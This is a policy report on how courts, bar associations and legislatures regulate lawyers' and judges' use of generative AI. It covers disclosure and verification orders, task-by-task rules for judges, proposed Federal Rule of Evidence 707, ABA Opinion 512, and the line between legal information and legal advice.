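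State courts disagree about whether to require disclosure of AI use. New York's state courts discourage judges from requiring it, so a lawyer who uses AI for a brief may have to disclose it in Broderick's court but not in a state court nearby. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, which took effect in January 2025, also advises against requiring disclosure in pleadings, on the view that judges and lawyers should expect people to use AI. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) has since announced an 18-member standing committee to recommend safeguards and oversight for AI in the courts. In January 2026, by contrast, Miami-Dade and Broward counties in Florida adopted rules requiring disclosure.

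### Counting the rules

In June 2026 the Ropes & Gray tracker labeled 5 entries as prohibiting AI, 145 as requiring disclosure or verification, and 357 as suggesting caution. It labeled 660 entries as concerning generative AI and 54 as concerning any AI, which implies a total of about 714. Of that total, fewer than 1% prohibit AI, about a fifth require disclosure or verification, and half suggest caution.

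The tracker lists standing orders together with rulings in single cases, and one entry can carry several labels, so these figures are not counts of rules. In a run of 24 entries that Ropes & Gray dated between mid-May and early December 2025, nearly all from New York, only four are general rules or policies. The other 20 are decisions in particular lawsuits, most about citations or quotations that someone suspected a chatbot of inventing.

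Broderick's disclosure rule accounts for three of the 24, once when the judge adopted it and twice when the judge reminded parties of it in later cases. All 11 entries labeled as urging caution are rulings in single cases, and at least eight of those are warnings to self-represented litigants. The figure of 357 therefore mostly reflects how often judges have had to deal with bad filings, and is a poor measure of how many courts have chosen a gentle rule. To count the judges who require disclosure, someone would have to read the 145 entries and remove the repeats.

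The figure for bans is more useful because it's so small. The known bans on drafting come from a period of about a year:

- **June 2023:** Judge Molloy in Montana, for an out-of-state lawyer in one case
- **July 2023:** Judge Newman in southern Ohio
- **August 2023:** the Missouri court, for self-represented litigants
- **December 2023:** Judge Boyko in northern Ohio
- **April 2024:** Judge Coleman
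- **June 2024:** the federal court for western North Carolina, with its exception for AI inside research tools

That makes six bans, one more than the tracker's total two years later, so the firm must classify at least one of them differently. A total of five still suggests that courts issued few, if any, new bans in between. None of the four general rules in the 2025 sample bans drafting with AI either. Trackers can miss orders from obscure courts, but they added so many disclosure and verification entries over the same period that bans would still be comparatively rare unless the trackers had missed a lot of them.

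Judge Rosenstengel's courtroom ban in southern Illinois, mentioned earlier, covers a use that hardly existed when Starr wrote the first order. Judges also threaten individual litigants with bans. In *Celli v. New York City*, Judge John Cronan received many frivolous motions, most of them "transparently authored" by an AI tool. He imposed no penalty but warned that if the plaintiff filed any more such motions, he would require a sworn statement before each filing that AI had not been used on the document. Because such a ban follows proven misuse, it is easier to justify than a ban on everyone in the courtroom.

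### The objections, and how judges have answered them

Grossman, Grimm and Brown made the best-known argument against the early orders. Grimm is a retired federal judge, and the other two are computer science professors. They objected to the orders as a remedy but agreed that the problem was real. When they asked ChatGPT for a Tennessee case about dog noise, it gave them a Texas medical malpractice decision, and then on request wrote a newspaper story about the barking.

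Grossman and colleagues argued first that the orders are redundant. Someone who files a chatbot's citations without looking them up has already broken Rule 11, and a lawyer who does so has probably also broken the professional duties of competence and candor. If the threat of sanctions and public humiliation doesn't deter a lawyer, they couldn't see what another order would add.

In 2023, the federal court for eastern Texas adopted a local rule reminding everyone that Rule 11 applied to AI-assisted filings. Two years later, its judges decided to amend the rule. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* quotes their explanation that the court "has seen an increasing number of filings" with unverified AI content. The judges agreed that Rule 11 still applied but concluded that a reminder wasn't enough. The increase shows that a reminder can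 fail, but not that a stronger rule works, because AI use was rising quickly in those two years and bad filings might have increased under any rule.

The second objection was vagueness. It was unclear, for example, whether a lawyer who polishes a brief with Grammarly has to disclose it. Judge Kang's order avoids most of this problem by exempting spellcheckers, Microsoft Word, Westlaw, Lexis and billing software by name or type. But Kang needed around a thousand words to do it, and the list is going out of date because Word and Westlaw now have generative AI built in. Grossman and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023 and wanted rules that don't depend on the technology.

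Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker*, a project run by a Harvard law student, notes that rules which treat Lexis and Westlaw more leniently than other AI may disadvantage litigants who can't get access to them. Under such rules, a tenant fighting an eviction with a free chatbot has to disclose it, while a large firm can use the AI included in its subscription without telling anyone.

The third objection concerns lawyers' private preparation for a lawsuit, which American law generally lets them keep from the other side under the work-product doctrine. A notice that AI drafted pages 4 to 9 reveals something about how the lawyer works, but a chatbot log reveals far more because it can contain arguments the lawyer tried and dropped. Kang's order requires lawyers to keep records, such as their prompts, in case the court asks for them. Keeping these records doesn't by itself give the opponent access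 to them.

In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters of New York City*, a 2025 case, the court ordered the plaintiff to hand over a whole ChatGPT conversation. The plaintiff's side had used an excerpt from it while questioning the defendant's representative, and the excerpt summarized an article that the plaintiff later couldn't find. Because the plaintiff had introduced the conversation into the case, the ruling doesn't mean that a lawyer who only discloses using AI must hand over the prompts. A one-line disclosure like the one in Canada's Federal Court reveals almost nothing.

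The last objections were that a lawyer with cases before ten judges may have to follow ten different rules and face sanctions for missing one, and that nervous lawyers may avoid useful tools altogether. Baylson replied that he was "not banning AI", according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Magistrate Judge Fuentes in Chicago, another of the first four, came to agree with the critics and withdrew the order after about a year as unnecessary and slightly burdensome. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certification rule in November 2023 and dropped it the next year. According to Law360, some of the lawyers who commented called the rule unnecessary, and others said it didn't go far enough.

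Grossman and colleagues made one exception, for self-represented litigants. They saw no problem with requiring them to disclose AI help, much as some bar ethics committees require disclosure when a lawyer drafts a paper for someone else to sign. This is hard to reconcile with their worry that such orders would scare off the people who most need cheap legal help. They also wanted courts to use their websites to warn these litigants, which seems more useful, since many people who file fake citations don't know that chatbots invent them.

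In practice, judges are often lenient with people who have no lawyer. In the 2025 sample from Ropes & Gray, self-represented litigants mostly got warnings, while several lawyers got fines, orders to pay the other side's fees or referrals to disciplinary bodies. In *Perez v. Evans*, the plaintiff noted 17 times in one filing that ChatGPT had generated the material, but the filing still contained invented citations and quotations. The judge called such errors "a tremendous waste" of everyone's time but imposed no sanction, partly because the plaintiff had been open about using ChatGPT, which gives other litigants a reason to disclose their own use.

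### From single judges to whole courts

Critics of the early orders wanted technology-neutral rules that applied court-wide and were adopted after public comment. In 2026 several courts moved at least partly in that direction, and most of them required filers to vouch for what they cite.

In June, Connecticut's state judges adopted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violators can lose their case. The duty applies only if the filer used AI, so in a dispute the court may first have to establish where a bad citation came from.

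Florida's Supreme Court now requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, according to LaGrone (2026) in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*. The requirement covers a fake case whether a chatbot or a person invented it, although AI was the reason for the change, according to Rabb (2026) in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*.

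The most carefully drafted version is in the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), which the justices issued on June 26. Rule 13 is the state's counterpart to Rule 11. Under the existing text, a signature certifies that the signer has read the document and that, to the best of the signer's knowledge after reasonable inquiry, it isn't both groundless and brought in bad faith or to harass someone. The proposal changes this in three ways:

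- The signer represents that they have "verified its accuracy", including that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.
- That promise has no "to the best of my knowledge" attached. A signer who checks sloppily and sincerely believes a fake case is real has still made a false statement to the court.
- A filing can now break the rule by being groundless, in bad faith or harassing. Under the old text it had to be groundless and one of the other two.

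The justices softened the penalties to compensate. Judges must presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. Before they strike a filing, dismiss a case or hold someone in contempt, they must try lesser measures or explain why those wouldn't be enough. An official comment names AI as the main reason for the verification duty but adds that checking matters "regardless of whether artificial intelligence was used". The comment also excludes ordinary disagreements about what a real case means. That distinction may be hard to apply, because a chatbot that badly misdescribes a real decision has arguably fabricated a holding, but a lawyer can always call the result an aggressive interpretation.

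The Supreme Court of Texas took comments until September 1 and expected the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026. In early September, its *Rules Advisories* page still listed only the preliminary approval.

Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that in November the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. The Fifth Circuit had earlier declined to adopt a rule of this kind. From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit can respond to a violation by treating the affected argument as waived, striking the document, ending the appeal, or imposing fines and fees. Waiver is a sensible sanction because it removes the argument the fake citation was meant to support.

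Henderson also cites Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of court cases with hallucinated material, as finding that such cases fell worldwide in 2026, partly because the models had improved. The court tightened its rule in the same year, which is odd timing if error rates drive these rules. It may have been slow because appeals courts write rules in committees. Or the judges may think that even a falling number of fake cases is too many, which is reasonable when catching one takes a minute.

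### Rules that depend on the task

Almost all of these rules treat a filing as a single product. A few courts distinguish between the tasks that go into a lawsuit, and they are usually strictest about evidence.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, restricted the use of generative AI in a practice note that took effect in February 2025. Lawyers may use it to help write legal arguments if they verify the citations, and they may not leave that verification to another AI tool. Nobody may use it to generate the content of an affidavit or witness statement, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase what a witness says. An affidavit must state that nobody used it in these ways. Experts need the court's permission before they use it to draft any part of a report.

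The reasoning is mainly about the quality of evidence and has little to do with hallucinations. A witness statement is valuable because it records what one person saw or remembers, and a judge can learn from a hesitant or clumsy phrase. If software smooths out the wording, the statement may be worse evidence even if it contains no false facts. Better AI would make this problem worse because the smoothing would be harder to notice. Under an older direction in English civil procedure, which does not mention AI, a witness statement should similarly be in the witness's own words if practicable. However, lawyers have polished witness statements for as long as they have drafted them, so a court concerned about AI doing this should also be concerned about lawyers doing it.

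Transcripts raise a different question because anyone can compare them with the recording. In October 2026 the Texas Supreme Court heard argument on whether to bar lawyers from using AI voice transcription in depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. According to Law360's *Texas Justices Seem Hesitant To Ban AI Deposition Transcripts*, the justices seemed reluctant to impose an outright ban and pointed to existing safeguards for accuracy. This fits the idea that work needs less protection when it is easy to check.

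The one prominent attempt at a national rule for federal courts, proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, covers evidence produced by AI and would not affect how lawyers draft their briefs. Suppose a police officer runs a photo through facial recognition software and tells the jury that the software matched it to the defendant. If a human expert gave that opinion, Rule 702 would require the judge to check that it rested on reliable methods. An officer who only ran the software isn't an expert, so the result might reach the jury without that check. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to the software's output.

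The committee that writes these rules published a draft in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it for now. Its chair explained why in the Furman (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem already existed in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without a human expert to explain it.

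Committee members preferred a redraft that ordinarily requires such an expert but lets a judge accept other proof of reliability in "exceptional circumstances". Some commenters had suggested that unbiased validation tests could provide that proof, or that AI might one day validate itself, which would make an experts-only rule out of date. The redraft therefore reserves the explaining for a person by default, with an exception if the technology proves reliable, similar to the one Starr offered in 2023.

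None of this will bind a judge for a long time. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that lobbies on court procedure, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether Rule 707 and a companion draft, Rule 901(c), are needed. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing the prominent project", almost certainly Rule 707, amid complaints about the burden on litigators and trouble defining AI.

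## Court rules for judges and their staff

When a lawyer files a bad brief, the other side has a strong incentive to point out the errors before the judge relies on them, but a bad ruling takes effect before it is corrected, and the losing party has to pay for the appeal. Rule 11 covers only what lawyers and litigants file. Courts have therefore had to write separate AI rules for their own judges and staff, and the more detailed ones address each task separately.

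### New York's approved products and its reserved task

The New York State Unified Court System's October 2025 policy approves six AI products. Two are general chatbots, Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT, and the policy describes both as using OpenAI's GPT-4o or a similar model. A judge could probably get much the same summary from either, but staff may upload filed briefs only to Copilot Chat because it is private. The restriction is based on confidentiality rather than accuracy.

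The ban on paid ChatGPT subscriptions also suggests that accuracy wasn't the test, since OpenAI gives subscribers its stronger models. A separate clause bars staff from using a court device to access any AI program that requires payment, a subscription or agreement to terms of use, unless the court system provides the access. The policy doesn't explain the subscription ban, but the court system probably wants to control what it buys and which contracts it enters. The ban also excludes OpenAI's business subscriptions, which protect data better than the free version does.

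To protect confidentiality, New Jersey's courts built their own tool, which runs a commercial language model inside the judiciary's systems. The number of users grew from 11 in a pilot in early 2025 to more than 2,000, according to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*.

New York's policy also addresses accuracy, calling general-purpose AI programs, public or private, unsuitable for legal research and writing. That covers both chatbots on the approved list, which includes no legal research service. Yet ethics guidance attached to the New York State Unified Court System's December 2025 committee report allows judges to use approved tools to help draft or edit opinions. A judge may therefore apparently draft an opinion with Copilot Chat, despite the policy's position that such programs are unsuitable for legal writing. The state's Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics, which judges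 are supposed to ask about such questions, took no part in writing the guidance.

Under the policy, only judges may decide cases. They may not delegate their decisions to "any other person or entity", and they must make sure that AI tools are never "actually engaged in" the decisions they have an ethical duty to make. The policy bases this on older rules of judicial conduct and doesn't mention error rates, so a judge may not delegate a decision to any AI product, even a private system or a better model.

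The policy's rules on summaries are surprisingly light. It suggests that summarizing may be among AI's most valuable uses, and requires staff to check a summary against the original if colleagues will rely on it or the public will see it. A judge who has Copilot Chat condense a 300-page record for private reading has only the general duty to review AI output. If omissions are the hardest errors to catch, the judge's private summary should get the stricter check, because a missed fact can do the most damage when the person who misses it is deciding the case.

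The list may get shorter, because the committee expected that Copilot Chat might meet all the courts' needs after a two-month trial, and they could then reconsider ChatGPT. The trial, which had more than 200 participants, had ended by January 2026, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). The same release calls for strict limits on AI in crucial decisions such as bail and sentencing, even where it only assists.

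### California's binding rule and its advice for judges

California has separate provisions for judges deciding cases and for other court work. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required each court that did not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 15, 2025. Under Rule 10.430, the policy must cover all use by staff, and any use by judges outside their "adjudicative role", which means work other than deciding cases. Standard 10.80 covers judges' use of the technology when deciding cases.

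Both the rule and the standard tell people to keep confidential information out of public AI systems, avoid unlawful discrimination, take reasonable steps to verify the output, and remove biased or offensive material. The main difference is that the rule uses "must" and the standard uses "should". A judge therefore has to follow a binding policy when using AI to write a memo about courthouse parking, but has only advice to follow when using it to write a sentencing decision in a murder case.

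The Judicial Council of California's task force cited confidentiality, privacy, bias, safety and security as its reasons. These concerns matter at least as much when a judge is deciding a case. Administrators may have been reluctant to dictate how judges decide cases, and the state's Code of Judicial Ethics still applies to judges, according to a comment on the standard.

Oddly, the division also means that a staff attorney who drafts a ruling with AI has to follow the binding policy, while a judge who does the same without staff doesn't. The standard does advise judges to verify AI material that others prepare for them. The disclosure requirement applies only when AI produced all of a work that the court gives to the public, so one sentence written by a person would be enough to avoid it.

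Neither text reserves any task for a person. The drafters surely didn't mean to let chatbots deliver verdicts, and probably thought existing law already settled who decides a case.

### Federal guidance that the public can't read

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to its judges and staff on July 31, 2025, but hasn't published it. The best public account is an October 2025 letter from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about two judges' error-filled orders.

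The guidance is advisory. According to the letter, it cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends using extreme caution when AI helps with a novel legal question, independently verifying all AI output, and considering whether to disclose the use of AI. It also encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools.

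Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Law360 that "There are no standards right now" in the federal judiciary. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, he says in *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

Permanent rules could take a while, since Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said in September 2026 that further work might appear over the next year. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the group has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. Thomas's examples of current use are clerical. The federal appeals court for the western states uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. That court and two other appeals courts also use AI to check whether filings meet procedural and technical requirements. Even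 these checks can do harm, since a litigant could miss a deadline if the software wrongly flags a filing and nobody catches the mistake.

### Two task-by-task lists

Five judges, including Rodriguez, wrote a more specific list for American judges with Maura Grossman, a critic of the early disclosure orders. In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025) approve of AI for scheduling, standard notices, timelines of events, summaries of briefs and depositions, and preliminary translations. They also allow legal research if the developer trained the tool on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal sources. The guidelines are not binding and represent only the views of the six people who wrote them.

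They are cautious about drafting. AI may help draft routine administrative orders, but for opinions they mention only editing, proofreading and checking spelling and grammar. Judges may also use AI to look for legal authority that the parties left out of their briefs. This makes good use of the technology's strengths, since a person reading a brief is likely to miss such omissions.

They urge "great caution" in using AI to help with decisions about pretrial release or the consequences of a conviction, but they don't rule it out. They also say that how developers trained and tested the tool is critical. American courts were using statistical risk scores in these decisions long before chatbots, so a ban would have gone against existing practice.

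Kerala's policy for district judges, described earlier, is much stricter. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reproduces its ten guidelines. The policy bans using AI to reach "any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances". Judges should avoid ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and may use an approved tool only for its intended purpose. A qualified translator or the judge must check translations of legal texts, and a person must supervise the software even when it schedules cases.

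SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) calls the clause on decisions "a firm red line". A judge working alone could violate it unnoticed, but Kerala's courts must also record every use of AI, including the tool and how a person verified the result. None of the published American texts above requires such a log. Without one, a ban on deciding with AI depends almost entirely on the judge's honesty, though a dishonest judge could also leave entries out of a log.

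### The rules compared by task

The table shows only what each text covers, so other law may still bar a machine from deciding a matter marked "not reserved". The federal column is based on the letter to Grassley.

| Task | New York | California | Federal guidance | Dixon and colleagues | Kerala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Yes, with review | Local policy | Yes, with review | Yes | Yes, under constant supervision |
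| Translation | Yes, with review | Local policy | Yes, with review | Preliminary versions | Yes, if a translator or judge checks it |
| Summary | Yes; compare with the original if others rely on it | Local policy for staff, advice for judges | Yes, with review | Yes, with verification | Only with a tool approved for it |
| Research | As an aid; verify citations without AI | Local policy for staff, advice for judges | Yes; extreme caution on novel questions | Yes, with a suitable legal tool | Yes; verify every citation |
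| Drafting | Yes, including opinions | Local policy for staff, advice for judges | Yes, with review | Routine orders; only editing for opinions | Unclear |
| Findings of fact | No AI investigation outside the record | Not reserved | Not mentioned | AI may prepare timelines | Judge only |
| Outcome | Judge only | Not reserved | Advice against delegating | Judge only | Judge only |
| Sentence | Judge only | Not reserved | Advice against delegating | Great caution with AI help | Judge only |

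All five call for a person to check what AI produces, and none forbids using AI for scheduling. Four leave the decision to the judge. California's doesn't address this, but that hardly implies disagreement. For England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on October 9, 2026, likewise says AI will "support but not replace" judicial decisions.

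The rules differ mainly on drafting and findings of fact, the steps just before the outcome. Of the five, only Kerala explicitly reserves findings for judges. In a car crash case, a judge who accepts an AI tool's account of which driver ran the red light may have little left to decide.

The rules on AI get stricter as the work gets closer to the verdict. This fits the arguments about legitimacy and responsibility better than the argument about harm, because mistakes in earlier work can also do serious harm. A scheduling error can keep a defendant in jail for an extra week. A summary that leaves out an alibi can do far more harm, but the rules restrict AI less in writing the summary than in writing the judgment that relies on it.

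The European Union's AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" if courts use it to research and interpret facts or law, or to apply the law to the facts. Courts may still use these tools, but developers must manage the risks and design the tools so that people can oversee them, and users have duties as well. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not classed as high-risk. The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, at the latest.

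### Asking a model what a word means

The outcome of many contract disputes depends on the meaning of one word. If a judge asks a chatbot what that word means, it is hard to say whether the chatbot is helping with the decision or making it.

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court in Atlanta, suggested in a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) that judges consider using language models as one source on the ordinary meaning of words. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's backyard, and a girl hurt herself on it. Snell's insurance covered landscaping, so the parties argued over whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. Newsom asked ChatGPT, which replied that it could. The court decided the case on another ground, so the answer didn't affect the outcome.

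One argument for letting judges use language models to interpret words is that judges have consulted dictionaries for centuries, often picking the one that suits their argument, and nobody calls that delegation. A dictionary has no entry for putting a trampoline in the ground, but a language model has learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing and can take context into account. Surveys and expert linguists can also provide evidence of how people use a word, but they cost money. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that models could give courts a cheap and accessible way to estimate what the parties to a contract meant.

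Supporters can also point out that judges already get a great deal of help from law clerks, who research the law, draft opinions and sometimes recommend a result. Nichole Patton, a judge in Chicago, told Law360 that AI is there to assist judges "just like you have a law clerk". Supporters can argue that using AI for a first draft is not in itself improper delegation, since many judges already let someone else write theirs.

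Opponents reply that lexicographers define "landscaping" without knowing about Snell's trampoline. A judge who asks a model whether installing this trampoline was landscaping is asking it to apply the contract to the facts, which is the judge's job. Asking how people generally use the word is closer to consulting a dictionary. Opponents add that a clerk works for the judge, knows the case file and can defend a recommendation when the judge questions it. A model can also defend its answer, but its explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer.

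A second objection is that the parties may never see the judge's exchange with the AI. Dixon and colleagues warn that a judge who gets analysis or advice from AI risks relying on outside information that the parties have had no chance to rebut. This is a serious problem in contract cases, because American courts often treat the meaning of an ambiguous term as a question of fact, to be settled with evidence such as the parties' emails and past dealings. The parties may have used a word in an unusual way that no general-purpose model would predict. New York's ethics guidance forbids using AI to investigate facts independently or add to the evidence, and a judge who asks AI about an ambiguous term could break that rule. A judge in Kerala who adopted the answer would probably break the rule there against using AI to arrive at a finding.

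The answers can also be unstable. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation could change with the wording of the question and the choice of model. Newsom ran a small consistency check in a later case, *United States v. Deleon* (2024), by asking three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The answers varied in wording but were similar in substance. This suggests that answers stay fairly stable when the same question is repeated, but it doesn't test different phrasings. The models had also probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 30 people would be.

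A judge who asks an AI a question delegates the decision only if he or she is ready to accept whichever answer comes back. Only the judge can know whether that happened, and even the judge may not be sure. Dixon and colleagues warn of "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI answer without checking it, and a judge who has already read a confidently worded answer may find it hard to consider the word's meaning afresh.

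New York's conduct rules let a judge get advice on the law from a disinterested expert if the judge tells the parties who the expert is, gives them a copy of any written advice and lets them respond. The ethics guidance cites this rule next to its warnings about AI, but doesn't say whether a chatbot counts as an expert. Treating a chatbot as one for questions of meaning would be sensible, and better than trying to police what a judge was thinking. The judge would write down a provisional reading before consulting it, then give both sides the exact question and the full answer.

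Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). When both sides are present, a judge can read the AI's answer aloud and ask the lawyers what is wrong with it.

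## Bar guidance and the rule against practicing law without a license

Much of what lawyers do never reaches a judge, so court rules don't cover it. Bar associations advise lawyers on that work too, but rarely ban AI from any of it. Lawyers have long given research and drafting to paralegals and students without law licenses, as long as a lawyer supervises the work and takes responsibility for it. Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance from July 2024, largely extends that arrangement to generative AI.

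The rules are much stricter for AI that advises the public with no lawyer involved. State laws against practicing law without a license may forbid this altogether, however good the advice is.

### What the national opinion asks of lawyers

The opinion comes closest to reserving tasks for lawyers when it discusses competence. Lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgment. Because the limit applies only to AI alone, AI may write the analysis behind the advice, or a first draft of the settlement letter, if a lawyer then exercises judgment on it.

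How much a lawyer needs to check AI's work depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants AI to summarize a large set of contracts can first read a sample and compare it with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not have to read the rest. Less checking may also be needed when the tool was built for legal work or when the lawyer uses it only for ideas.

The opinion gives no sample size, which is an important omission. Suppose a lawyer has 500 leases, checks the summaries of 30 and finds no mistakes. A tool that gets 1 summary in 50 wrong would pass that test more than half the time, and would leave about nine bad summaries among the other 470. Nine bad summaries may be acceptable for a rough overview, but not if one missed clause could ruin a purchase.

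The duty of confidentiality restricts what information lawyers can enter into an AI tool more than which tasks they can use it for. If a tool learns from what users type, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering anything about the case. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the risk. The lawyer can still ask the tool a general question that reveals nothing about the client.

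Lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI when a client asks and, even if the client doesn't ask, when AI will influence an important decision. They don't have to disclose every other use. A lawyer who uses a chatbot's forecast of the verdict to decide whether the client should settle must therefore tell the client.

Lawyers can rely less on spot checks for court papers because of their duty of candor. They must review the AI's analysis and citations before filing and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a controlling decision. Under the duty to supervise, the lawyers who run a firm must set clear policies on AI and train their staff. The opinion thus lets firms decide whether to ban particular tasks.

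The last duty, to charge reasonable fees, limits what lawyers can earn from using AI but doesn't put any task off-limits. If a lawyer who charges by the hour spends 15 minutes instructing the tool and an hour checking a draft that used to take five hours to write, the lawyer may bill for only 75 minutes. The opinion adds that keeping the old flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster.

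### Where states have departed from it

Virginia's bar departs from the national position on flat fees. Its Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 (2025) treats time as only one factor in a reasonable fee, so a lawyer who now finishes a will in one hour instead of four needn't cut the price for that reason alone. New York's bar is closer to the national position. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) says the bar advises lawyers to bill for the time they spend checking AI but not for the time AI saves.

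The bigger change concerns AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Opinion 512 mostly assumes that a lawyer reads the AI's output before anyone acts on it. But an agent can email a settlement offer, and the other side may accept before the lawyer sees the message. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, include a separate guideline on systems with authority to act.

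Florida's bar may go further by naming tasks that AI agents should never do. Its proposed advisory opinion lists taking depositions, negotiating claims and anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). It also advises lawyers to tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program. A bar committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and final approval would probably come in the spring.

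The list makes sense for agents because a lawyer can't review an agent's deposition question before the witness hears it. The catch-all about judgment is harder to apply, because choosing which emails need a quick reply also takes some judgment, and few lawyers would mind an agent doing that.

In August 2025, the California Supreme Court asked the state bar to consider adding AI to its binding conduct rules. A bar committee proposed additions to six existing rules, an approach that LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) attributes to a view that AI sharpens existing duties. The committee revised the draft in June 2026 after public comments. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now calls for lawyers to use professional judgment about what they put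 into AI and what they get out. The proposed rule for citations is stricter. With no exception for trusted tools, lawyers would have to verify that every authority they cite to a court exists and is accurate, and make sure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

The State Bar of California's second comment period closed on August 6, but the bar hasn't adopted the changes. In early December, its *Public Comment* page again listed AI amendments, with comments open until January 12, 2027.

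Adoption would also change less than it seems to, because the June draft puts the new language in the official comments to the rules. In California, those comments guide lawyers but are not themselves a basis for discipline. The draft leaves out AI agents, even though the court had asked about them. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* made the same point about the first draft. The bar covers agents in its separate practical guidance instead.

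California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on September 30, 2026. From January 1, 2027, the law bars lawyers in the state from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that lawyers must also personally verify every citation in a court filing, even one that came from a colleague or an old brief. Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately, may not delegate any part of their decision-making to AI.

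People already disagree about what the delegation ban means. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), based on the governor's announcement, describes it as barring lawyers from delegating core work "such as drafting briefs" to AI. The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, thinks AI can still help with drafting if lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment. In *SB 574 Advances*, Farella Braun + Martel, another firm, expects little change. The firms' reading is more plausible, because the same law requires lawyers to verify AI output and correct its mistakes, which would be largely pointless if they couldn't use AI to draft.

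Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* partly agrees but argues that a statute is more uniform and easier to enforce than a mix of court rules and bar opinions.

### When information becomes legal advice

The definition of "practice of law" also determines what a chatbot may do for someone who has no lawyer. Each state has its own definition, often a vague one. Under a typical test, proposed by an American Bar Association task force in 2002, practicing law means applying legal principles and judgment to another person's circumstances or goals. A general statement about the law is therefore legal information, which anyone may publish, while a recommendation about what a particular person should do is legal advice. Court clerks apply this distinction every day when,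 for example, they give a tenant the form for answering an eviction lawsuit and explain the deadline but can't say which defenses to claim.

Suppose a tenant withholds a month's rent because the landlord won't repair the heating, receives an eviction notice, and asks a chatbot for help.

| Request | Likely category |
|---|---|
| How long tenants in the state have to answer an eviction lawsuit | Information |
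| Which defenses the state's law allows | Information |
| Whether this notice requires a response in court | Probably advice |
| Whether to use the broken heating as a defense | Advice |
| A finished answer to file with the court | Usually the practice of law, unless the software only puts the tenant's own words into a standard form |

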